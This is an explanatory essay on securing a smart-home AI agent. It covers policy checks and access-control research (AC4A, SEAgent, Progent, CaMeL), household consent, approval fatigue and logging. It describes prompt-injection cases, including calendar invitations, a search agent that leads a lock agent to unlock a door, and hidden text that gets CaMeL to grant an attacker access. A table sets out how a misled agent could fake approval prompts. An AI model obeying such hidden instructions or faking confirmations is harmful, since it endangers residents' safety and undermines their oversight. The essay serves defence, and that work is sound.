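Developers can reasonably reply that training is shrinking the problem. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, so that it can make its other models more resistant before wider release. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. In its coding test, the rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. If p falls to a tenth of its value, so does the expected number of successful attacks, provided that attackers don't improve as well.

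But a newer or more capable model isn't always harder to mislead. In the same browser test without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93%. An update may change the model an agent program uses, so the resident might not know which rate applies. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Residents may also respond to safer models by giving them more access. Suppose attacks become a tenth as likely to succeed, and a resident then lets the agent control her windows. If she considers an open window in an empty house 20 times as bad as a week of wasted heating, her expected loss from an attack that opens the windows is twice what it used to be from an attack on the heating.

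## Checking each action outside the model

An agent can also misuse its permissions without an attacker, because models make mistakes. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tests models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. A model passes a control task only if the right devices end up in the right state and all unrelated devices stay unchanged.

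Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the 13 models. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on many home computers.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple control | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| Control of several devices or with conditions | 84.4% | 45.6% |
| Ambiguous requests | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Automations | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| Average of all seven categories | 85.2% | 56.5% |

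These scores combine wrong devices, wrong values and missed steps, so at most 6% of Gemini's simple commands can have gone to the wrong device. If a heating agent changed the temperature twice a day and failed 6% of the time, the resident could expect three or four failures in 30 days. Her agent would probably do better, since it repeats the same few commands and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The automation scores are more worrying because a faulty rule keeps running until someone notices it.

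A resident may also ask for something impossible, such as turning on an air purifier in a room that has none. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on such requests, which they were supposed to answer with an error. With worked examples in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o returned an error for 87.1% of impossible requests about one device. When a request involved several devices and every part was impossible, it succeeded 61.9% of the time with examples and never without them. When a request mixed possible and impossible parts, it got everything right only 23.4% of the time.

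The failures Li and colleagues counted include answers in the wrong format as well as cases where the model obeyed the request, such as when GPT-4o sent a command to a purifier that didn't exist. *SimuHome* (2025) distinguishes a model that misses the contradiction in a request from one that notices it but responds incorrectly.

A command to a missing purifier does no harm, because the hub has nothing to switch on. The model could do harm if it picks a real device instead. Narrow permissions reduce this risk, since an agent with access to only one thermostat can't turn up the wrong one.

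When Jimenez gave his agent a short list of the home's devices at startup, with their rooms, units and permitted values, invalid tool calls fell from about one in three to fewer than one in 20. But a valid call can still be a mistake, so something other than the model has to decide which calls may run.

### What a policy check does

A policy check is a decision made by ordinary software, outside the model, on whether a proposed action may run. The credential broker is a good place for it, because the broker holds the hub's token and the agent doesn't. When the agent wants to change the heating, the check works as follows:

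1. The model proposes a call, consisting of a tool and its inputs.
2. The broker holds the call and identifies the caller from the agent's credential.
3. It works out which device the call would reach.
4. It gathers any context the rules need, such as the time and the occupancy sensor's readings.
5. It compares the caller, device, action, parameters and context with the rules.
6. It allows the call, refuses it, or escalates it by asking a person to decide.
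7. It records the decision and returns the result or an error to the model.

Step 3 matters because names can change. If someone renames an electric heater "thermostat", a rule that checks only the name will apply to the heater. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, ZTAC, that identifies the actual target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms that the operation reaches that target.

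The context in step 4 should come from the hub. If the broker relied on the model to report whether anyone was home, hidden instructions could make the model give a false answer.

### The example grant as rules

The resident could write the example grant as a short list in which the first matching rule applies. The syntax is invented.

```
caller:  heating-agent
expires: 2027-01-09 09:00 UTC

1  allow   occupancy-sensor   read
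2  allow   front-door-lock    read_lock_state
3  ask     thermostat         set_heating   if 18 < celsius <= 21

and home empty for 24 hours
4  allow   thermostat         set_heating   if 16 <= celsius <= 21
5  refuse  everything else
```

The resident adds rule 3, which was not in the original grant, because of attacks like the calendar invitation that kept an empty house warm. The agent can still warm the house before the family gets home from work, because the house has been empty for less than 24 hours.

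| Proposed call | Context | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the heating to 18 °C | Everyone left an hour ago | 4 | Allow |
| Set the heating to 21 °C | Nobody has been home for three days | 3 | Ask the resident |
| Set the heating to 22 °C | The resident is at home | 5 | Refuse |

As with Matter's check, the model's reasons don't affect the result. If the model sets the temperature to 16 °C on a cold night because it confused two dates, rule 4 still allows it.

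### AC4A: permissions on resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources, such as a month in a calendar, rather than to tools. Resources can contain other resources, so permission for a year also covers the months in it. Each permission also names an action, such as reading or creating.

When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application's developer works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the resources the agent already has permission to use in that way:

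remaining = needed − granted

AC4A allows a call only if the agent has every permission the call requires. Suppose the agent asks for the state of every device in the hall but has permission to read only the sensor and the lock. AC4A refuses the call because the hall also has a thermostat, which the agent doesn't have permission to read. A dashboard shows the resident which permission was missing.

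The resident creates the permissions herself or has a model draft them from a plain description. She can also choose whether, after a refusal, the agent asks her for permission, looks for a way around the obstacle, or proposes a new permission for her to approve. In a fourth option, called YOLO, a model grants the missing permission automatically. Sharma and Grossman say this isn't secure and is suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough.

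The AC4A paper demonstrates the system with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. An agent that only had permission to read the June calendar could not read July or add an event in June. The same permissions worked when the agent used a browser, because AC4A hid the parts of a page that the agent wasn't allowed to use. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how many tasks it interrupts or how much delay it adds.

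For the example home, AC4A has some practical problems:

- It can't yet compare numbers, so the hub's maker would have to define "heating from 16 to 21 °C" as a separate resource.
- Permissions last until someone removes them.
- If permissions overlap, removing one may change nothing. An agent that has lost its permission for the lock can still use it through a permission for the whole hall.
- A permission can grow. If an update adds PIN codes as a part of the lock, permission to read the lock will include them.

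AC4A's checks also depend on the developer's function. If the function leaves out a resource that a call uses, AC4A doesn't check that resource and may allow a call it should block. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions the most significant practical limitation.

### SEAgent: following information to an action

AC4A checks what a call would affect but not what led to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which records the path that information took before each call. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which software enforces rules that the controlled program can't change.

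SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow wherever information passes between them. Someone labels each tool in advance by whether it works on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. Rules then block certain paths, such as one from unfiltered outside information to a change made by a tool of moderate or high sensitivity.

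In one of the researchers' cases, a resident had installed a search agent whose hidden instructions made it ask a second agent, which controlled the lock, to open the front door. The lock agent was a confused deputy because it was trustworthy and had permission to unlock the door, but was acting on the search agent's request. SEAgent traced the path from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlock command and blocked the command.

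Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests. A model labeled first and people corrected its work, though the researchers recommend that developers do the labeling for real products. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. This result depends on correct labels, and the researchers designed the rules for the kinds of attack they tested.

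They measured the cost on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks, with SEAgent's memory component switched on.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, tasks with one tool | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct calls, tasks with two tools | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Correct calls, all tasks | 73.0% | 68.3% |
| Time per task with one tool | 1.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

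The researchers call the overall difference modest, but the drop in two-tool tasks is large. A version of the test without the memory component also showed a drop in these tasks, from 79.3% to 71.3%. Most of the extra time comes from the memory component, which uses a model to choose what to carry over from earlier requests. In a separate test, the policy checks took about 3 to 6 milliseconds.

In the version without memory, SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The example home would have the same problem if the agent used the calendar to plan the heating. If the thermostat were labeled moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the stranger's invitation, but also every heating change the agent tried to make after reading the calendar. If the thermostat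 were labeled "low", SEAgent would allow both. Disconnecting the calendar would avoid this choice.

SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, whereas the resident's list refuses it. Allowing by default interrupts fewer tasks, but a new tool is unprotected until someone labels it and a rule covers it. For a home with a smart lock, refusing by default is safer.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

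Progent, by Shi and colleagues, works much like the resident's list. According to Sharma and Grossman, a developer writes rules that allow a tool, forbid it, or allow it only with certain inputs, and ordinary software checks each call against them. A temperature limit should fit this design well, since temperature is one of the tool's inputs.

The rules apply to individual tools, so a developer can overlook a tool. If the hub has one tool for setting the temperature and another for choosing a preset, each needs its own limit. AC4A could cover both with a single permission for the thermostat. Zhou and Zhang note that Progent requires approval before a policy expands, so an agent can't give itself more permissions after it is refused.

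Sharma and Grossman compare the designs without measuring them, so they don't show how many ordinary tasks Progent's rules interrupt. Progent's rule checks probably add as little delay as SEAgent's, because both systems use ordinary software to check calls against fixed rules.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is designed to keep hidden instructions from influencing which tools an agent uses. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the sequence of tool calls. A second model reads outside text, such as messages, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each call.

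In the example home, the planning model might produce the plan "Find the family's return time in the calendar, then set the heating to 20 °C an hour earlier." A stranger's invitation can't add an unlock command to this plan because the planning model never receives the invitation, but the stranger could still change the return time.

Ji and colleagues exploited this weakness in a simulated home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the message also contained hidden text with the attacker's ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access.

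The interpreter tracks the source of each value, so a policy could refuse any ID that came from a message. This would have stopped the attacker, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, because she had told the agent to take the ID from the message. She could instead type the ID herself or confirm it before the agent grants access.

The user's request determines the plan, but a developer or household still has to write the policies. Ji and colleagues didn't measure how often CaMeL fails at ordinary tasks. CaMeL should suit requests whose steps are clear from the start, but it will probably have more trouble when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next, as with "deal with the heating engineer's message".

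### Offering the agent fewer tools

The internet draft by Jimenez recommends limiting the agent's tools before the model makes any call. The agent should receive only the tools relevant to the current request, so a message about running late should not give it access to the thermostat. A confused model is less likely to try to use the lock if it never receives a tool for it.

The draft sorts actuators, which are devices that change something physical, into three tiers:

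- **Autonomous:** the agent may use lights, blinds and thermostats within safe limits without asking each time, provided that the device enforces its own safety limits and the system logs every action.
- **Confirmation-required:** the user must approve each action on a lock, an alarm or anything else with irreversible or dangerous effects.
- **Restricted:** the agent doesn't receive the tool for this request.

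The tier depends on what the device does, not on how confident the model is, which is sensible because a model can be confident and wrong. But the system bases the tier partly on the device's own description, and the draft warns that a malicious device could supply a misleading one. The household should therefore set the lock's tier manually.

The draft doesn't specify how to choose the relevant tools. If a model chooses them, it should receive only the user's request, so that text in a calendar invitation can't influence the choice. The draft also doesn't measure how often a task fails because the agent lacks a tool it needs. It suggests a limit of six steps per request, which would keep a confused agent from continuing for long.

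In this draft, the agent writes Python code that calls the tools. If that code can also open its own network connections, leaving a tool off the list may not stop the agent from reaching the device, so the code also needs a sandbox.

### Mistakes in the rules

A policy check will reliably enforce a rule even if the rule is bad. Suppose the resident says, "Keep the house comfortable, but don't waste heat", and a model turns this into a range of 16 to 24 °C. The check will then allow 24 °C every time, even when that wastes heat. A labeling mistake has a similar effect in SEAgent. If the unlock tool had been labeled "low" sensitivity, the rule against unverified agents would not have protected the door.

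Hidden instructions can also influence a model that writes rules, as Sharma and Grossman warn about their own drafting feature. A system called Conseca reduces this risk by giving the rule-writing model only trusted information, such as the user's request, though the model can still misunderstand the user.

The resident can test the rules safely by disconnecting the broker from the hub and submitting requests that fall within and outside each limit. Testing five rules this way is much easier than testing fifty.

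Even correct rules may be too rigid. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that access control for agents needs more options than allowing or refusing a request. They propose a separate reasoning system that considers who is asking and why, and can shorten or censor an answer. This is a position paper with no tests, and a system that interprets language could be misled. But a home can use part of the idea without a model. The broker could answer "locked" or "unlocked" and leave out the lock's history, which would give the agent what it needs without the broker having to judge the agent's motives.

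### Permitted actions that do harm together

If the agent also has permission to send messages, it can pass on what it reads from the occupancy sensor and the lock. A check that looks at each call separately would allow both reads and the message.

A check that keeps a record of earlier calls can block the message. One of SEAgent's rules stops an agent from sending email after it has read sensitive personal data. Zhou and Zhang describe another design, Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of the session and blocks forbidden combinations. Someone still has to anticipate each combination and write a rule for it.

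Repetition can also do harm. An agent that switches a thermostat between 16 and 21 °C every minute stays within its allowed range, but it could wear out the boiler. The rules could limit the number of changes per hour, and the broker could count them.

Retries complicate such limits. If the agent gets no answer after asking a tool to set the temperature to 18 °C, it can safely ask again. If the tool instead raises the temperature by one degree, a second request may raise it twice. Software can often recognize a repeated request by an identifier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may try a different tool after a timeout, so the second attempt looks like a new request. Tools that set a fixed value are therefore safer for a home agent.

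### Actions that bypass the check

A policy check, like Google's block on unlocking, applies only to requests that pass through it. If the laptop also has a login for the thermostat maker's cloud, the agent can bypass the check by setting 22 °C through that cloud. A Matter device's own access control list applies to every Matter request the device receives.

The broker therefore has to hold the only credentials that work, and a sandbox has to keep the agent away from the broker's files and the devices.

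Some researchers place the check closer to the operating system or the network. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which confines the MCP server's process, and ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests. These can catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss, but they check lower-level operations, so someone has to work out which web request corresponds to "unlock the door".

A tool can also do more than its name suggests. After an update, the tool that sets the heating might begin sending each change to an advertising company. Its name and inputs would stay the same, so the rules would still allow the tool. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list what a tool reads and changes, what it sends, and to whom. A contract for a cloud service is hard to verify because outsiders can't inspect the service's code.

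### What researchers haven't solved

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin when the agent chooses a plan. The heating agent could find out whether anyone is home from the occupancy sensor or from the camera. If it chooses the camera and asks for exactly the access it needs, the request is as narrow as that plan allows, yet the plan itself is needlessly intrusive. They express the better choice as

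A(π) ⊆ G,

where π is a plan that does the job well enough, A(π) is the authority it needs, and G is what the user has already granted. An agent should look for such a plan before it asks for more. The difficulty is that it may need some access just to find out which plans would work. They suggest granting limited access for this exploration first, and then a separate permission for anything more.

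Agents also lose track of which decisions each source may influence. An agent can use a calendar to find out when the family will return, but not as permission to unlock the door for a guest. When an agent summarizes several messages, "the neighbor asked for access" may turn into "the neighbor has access". Restricting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this, since a single "yes" from the wrong person could open the door. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its original source and to the decisions that source may influence. Keeping those links accurate through repeated rewriting remains an open problem.

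When something goes wrong, some services can cancel a pending request or report whether it finished, and others can't. If the thermostat's cloud stops responding during a change, it may be unclear whether the broker should count that change toward the hourly limit. Counting it could block a useful change later, but ignoring it could allow more changes than the limit permits.

Better tests would make it easier to compare designs. Zhou and Zhang recommend tests that accept any authorized way of completing a task, change permissions while the agent is working, and introduce failures such as timeouts. These tests would count the forbidden actions that the check allowed, the legitimate ones it refused, and the interruptions to the user. They would also measure delay and identify permissions the agent never used. For example, an agent with access to the lock might control the heating for 30 days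 without touching the door, and a test that recorded only its actions would miss its unneeded access to the lock.

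## Who in the household consents, and when the agent must ask

The resident has made every decision about the agent so far. She approved the example grant, and the broker asks her whenever a rule leaves the decision to a person. Suppose she lives with her partner and their eight-year-old, and a cleaner comes on Fridays. The occupancy sensor reports to the agent when any of them is in, but only the resident agreed to that.

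*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) calls people in the cleaner's position bystanders, because devices they have no meaningful control over collect data about them. Domestic workers often work under surveillance with no say in whether the household installs it. The platforms don't require their agreement either. On Google Home, only an administrator can share devices and data with outside services, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025).

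### What owners would let other people do

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as watching live video, and decided whether each of six kinds of people should be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

The answers differed between actions on the same device. For a smart lock, an average of 25.6% would never let the other person answer the door remotely, while 76.8% would never let them delete the lock's activity log. The answers also depended on the person's role. Because a babysitter is there to look after a child, only a third would never let one watch live video, compared with 57.1% for a visiting relative. Only about 19 people answered for each action, so these percentages are rough, and the situations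 were hypothetical.

In 2023, He, Reitinger and colleagues asked 1,992 device owners how comfortable they would be sharing data with other people (*Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes*). The table compares their survey with the 2018 survey, which was about using devices.

| Person | Would always allow use (2018) | Odds of being comfortable sharing data, relative to a neighbor (2023) |
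|---|---|---|
| Spouse or partner | 93.5% | 27.1 |
| Child | 8.3% | 12.2 |
| Babysitter | 10.3% | 3.2 |
| Visiting relative (2018) or guest (2023) | 18.1% | 2.2 |
| Neighbor | 0.7% | 1 |

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so an odds ratio of 12 doesn't mean 12 times as many people. Under the researchers' model, about 8% of owners would be comfortable sharing camera video with a neighbor, 50% with their child and 69% with their partner.

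The results for children look contradictory, but the researchers suggest that owners worry about a child misusing a device and see less harm in a child seeing its data. The child was also eight in the first survey and 12 in the second. Platforms may be more permissive than parents. CE Pro reports that Google lets children under 13 join a home and unlock the front door after school, while most participants in 2018 wanted an eight-year-old supervised.

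In the newer survey, the type of data mattered more than the device that collected it. Only 28.2% of respondents were uncomfortable sharing utility data, such as heat consumption, but 59.4% were uncomfortable sharing whether anyone was home. Owners considered the lock's history the most sensitive and the thermostat's the least. People are therefore likely to mind the example grant's two read permissions more than its permission to change the heating.

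Explicit approval also made a large difference. About half of those who were uneasy about sharing became comfortable if the recipient needed their approval, and 47% of those who had been comfortable became uneasy without it. But both surveys asked the person in charge of the devices, so they don't show what a cleaner or guest would accept. Neither survey included an AI agent among the recipients.

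Detailed rules for every person may not be worth the effort in a home where people trust each other. He et al. cite a small study of couples, families and friendly roommates that found no need for such rules, but point out that roommates can be strangers and that a partner may become less trusted. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019) describes an app with several simpler features, including activity notifications, that seven households tried for a month. A notification would suit the example home, since the partner would at least learn that the resident had connected an agent.

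### One agent with several users

Suppose the partner can also send the agent messages. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent has to keep track of who is speaking, and that it may have more information than any one user should see.

A Google Home administrator can hide camera and lock history from a member, but an agent connected through the administrator's account may still reveal it if that member asks. This is another confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the broker should identify who made each request by that person's own login, and allow the request only if both the agent's grant and the person's permissions cover it.

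Two users can also make conflicting requests. If the resident asks for 18 °C and her partner asks for 21 °C, the example grant allows both requests. Without an explicit rule, the model may favor whoever writes more assertively. A rule that the latest request from an adult at home wins would be crude but predictable.

### Misuse by partners and former partners

*A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) lists stalking, spying through cameras and doorbells, and partner abuse among the crimes that home devices make easier. The abuse can include coercive control or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own perception). *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) summarizes research on how people spy on their partners, including through shared accounts, router monitoring and hidden recording devices. A survey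 of online shops found more than 2,000 products that someone could use this way. These findings show that the methods are easy to obtain, but not how common the abuse is.

An abusive partner often has a valid login, so encryption and short-lived tokens don't keep him out. An agent with a searchable event history could make his surveillance much easier. If it were connected through Google's Home MCP, he could ask what time his partner left each day and who visited, instead of looking through weeks of clips in a camera app. He could also have the agent change the lights or heating at odd hours, and a log that named only the agent would make this look like a malfunction. These risks are inferred from what the tools can do, not from documented cases.

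The example grant reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The occupancy sensor reports only whether someone is home now, but an agent that reads it every ten minutes will soon have a record in its own conversation of when the home was occupied. The broker could limit this by giving the agent only whether the home has been empty for an hour, which is enough to control the heating.

### How often people approve requests

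Asking a person before each action is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people get used to saying yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

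Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers caught six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%.

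Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Residents may do better, since "unlock the front door" is easier to understand than a line of code, and a home agent is unlikely to ask 50 questions in one sitting.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan whose results are consistent with this. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

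Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their own use of agents. They conclude that a permission system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If a home agent offers "always allow" after the tenth approval, a tired resident may grant permanent permission out of habit.

### Predicting what the user would say

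Software could instead learn from a resident's past answers and decide for her. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people to each make 20 decisions about whether an imaginary assistant could share their data with a tool, including some data the task didn't require. They then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

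The model was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when it had no history of the person's choices. When it decided only the cases it was confident about, it was right in 94.4% of them.

The model's reported precision was 92.8% and its recall 85.2%. If these figures treat "share" as the positive answer, which seems likely, the model would share something the user wanted to withhold in about 7 of every 100 automatic approvals, and would refuse about 15 of every 100 requests the user would have approved. In the example home, a wrong refusal might mean a cold room or an extra question, but a wrong approval could irreversibly reveal to a stranger that the house is empty.

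Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and people often chose badly, so a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes. No participant gave appropriate permissions for all the data. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

Choices about smart homes were unusually consistent, with about 85% of participants either allowing or refusing everything, which should make them easier to predict. But the study covered sharing data, not operating devices, and the only smart-home tool in the detailed results controlled lights. If a resident always shares data about her lights, an agent can't infer that she would let it operate the lock.

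### Asking less often, at moments that matter

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked about a whole task, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

A home agent that asked before every heating change might ask 60 times in 30 days. It would be better to ask the resident once about the grant and again only when something important changes, such as when the agent wants to:

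- use a device or action outside the grant
- create an automation that would continue after the grant ends
- share information about the home with someone new
- keep an empty house warm, as in the broker's rule

When it asks, the agent should also say whether she can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or an entire approach. If the agent wants to use the camera to see who is home, "not now" lets it ask again tomorrow, while "don't use the camera for this" means it should not ask again.

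If the agent asks less often, something else has to approve the actions it no longer asks about, and the household may not have chosen it. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default way to approve actions in Claude Code on several plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, starting the following week. A household that relied on Claude to ask before each tool call may now have a classifier approving those calls instead.

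The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, but turning the heating down while the resident's partner is asleep is none of these. In Wu and colleagues' design, strangers' choices also help determine what the resident's agent may share, yet her partner might have no influence.

In Yan's experiment, policies that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than individual approvals or automatic review by a model, so writing the rules at home isn't necessarily safer. But Anthropic's classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The household could use both, with its own rules setting the outer limits and a classifier that can only refuse or question actions within them. A faulty classifier could then interrupt the agent needlessly, but it couldn't give the agent access to a lock that the rules put off limits.

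### What a misled agent could fake

When the agent does need approval, hidden instructions may lead it to fake the question or the answer.

| Confirmation | What the agent could fake | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| On the agent's own screen | The wording, and the answer if it can control the screen | Very little |
| On a separate phone | A message beforehand that makes the request seem expected | The hub writes the question, and the agent can't use the phone |
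| By PIN | The whole confirmation, once it has the PIN | The resident enters the PIN only on the hub or the device |
| By pressing a button on the device | A reason to press it | The agent can't press it |

If the agent asks for consent on its own screen, the resident may approve a different action from the one she has in mind, as in the attack on Gemini that used phone notifications. Asking on a separate phone is much better if the hub writes the question from the actual request. The phone then shows "unlock the front door", even if the agent has told her to expect a question about the heating. This fails if the agent can control the phone.

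A PIN proves only that someone or something knows it. Pressing a button on the device is the hardest form of approval to fake, but it doesn't show who pressed the button, so a child or a guest could approve the request. The device also needs to have a button, because a hub that infers presence from a phone's location or a voice can be wrong. He and colleagues warn in the 2018 paper that someone can defeat voice authentication by replaying a recording, and an agent with access to a speaker might be able to do the same.

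For the example home, a phone prompt suits the rule about heating an empty house, since the resident is away when the agent asks. A button suits an indoor camera, because someone at home should know before the agent uses it. If the resident later lets the agent unlock the door, she should keep a key or keypad that works without the agent, so a missed prompt doesn't lock anyone out. The household could also require both adults to approve the camera, but an abusive partner can pressure the other into approving, and no form of confirmation can show that the other partner agreed freely.

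### When a resident moves out

Suppose the partner moves out on December 22, 12 days into the example grant. Removing him from the family's group chat with the agent isn't enough, because he may have several other ways in.

| What he has | How to end it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| An account on the hub | Delete it and any tokens it issued | He and his own agents can still log in |
| An app he linked to Google Home | Unlink him in the Google Home app | The app keeps its access through him |
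| A Matter fabric run by his platform | Remove it from every device | He can still control those devices |
| The thermostat maker's account, in his name | Reset the thermostat and register it again | He can change the heating through the cloud |
| The door code and the Wi-Fi password | Change both | He can get into the house or onto its network |
| Automations he created | Delete or rewrite them | They may keep running |
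| Saved clips and conversations | Ask him to delete them | He keeps them |

The Google Home app shows the resident which automations his linked apps created, along with each app's name. She has no control over the saved clips.

The example grant doesn't end when he leaves, because the resident approved it. The agent can keep controlling the heating until January 9, but it must stop accepting his messages.

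The situation is worse if the resident leaves and her partner stays. The agent keeps the access she granted through her account, so she can ask it from anywhere whether the house is empty and the door is locked. If she is the only administrator, he may have to reset the hub to remove her. A second administrator could remove her without a reset, but would also have full control while the couple live together.

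Removing an abusive partner's access can alert him. He may also be monitoring shared devices and accounts, so someone in this position should use a device he has never had access to, and preferably get advice from a domestic abuse service first.

Access that expires automatically would leave the resident less to remember. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype in which agents need a lease from a central authority to operate devices. The system rejects stale or unauthorized commands before they reach the device. If the hub gave the partner's agent a new lease each day, the resident would only have to stop the renewals to end its access. The researchers demonstrated three scenarios but didn't claim to have measured how such a system works in ordinary homes.

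### What the action log should record

A feature analysis by Alghamdi et al. found that most of the smart-home systems it examined keep detailed logs of what shared users do. For an agent, the log also has to connect each action to the person who asked for it. An entry could look like this:

```
time:       2026-12-28 22:40 UTC
asked by:   partner, with his own login
agent:      heating-agent
grant:      approved by resident, 2026-12-10
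request:    occupancy-sensor, read
decision:   allowed by rule 1
approval:   none required
result:     answered
```

This entry shows that, six days after he moved out, the partner was still checking whether anyone was home. A log that recorded only changes to devices would have omitted the check, and a log that named only the agent would have made it look like routine heating control.

For a change to the heating, the log should also include the old and new temperatures. If someone approved the action, the log should record who approved it, on which device and the wording of the question. It should also include refused requests, since repeated attempts to unlock the door may be the first sign that something has misled the agent. If an automation or a calendar entry prompted the action, the log should list that instead of a person.

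The log can become a tool for surveillance because it shows when people come and go, so the entry above leaves out the sensor's reading. Each adult could see their own requests and every use of the shared sensors and cameras, but not the other's private conversations with the agent. Nobody should be able to delete individual entries, and most participants in the 2018 survey would have refused to allow it. The hub could, however, delete all entries automatically after a few months.
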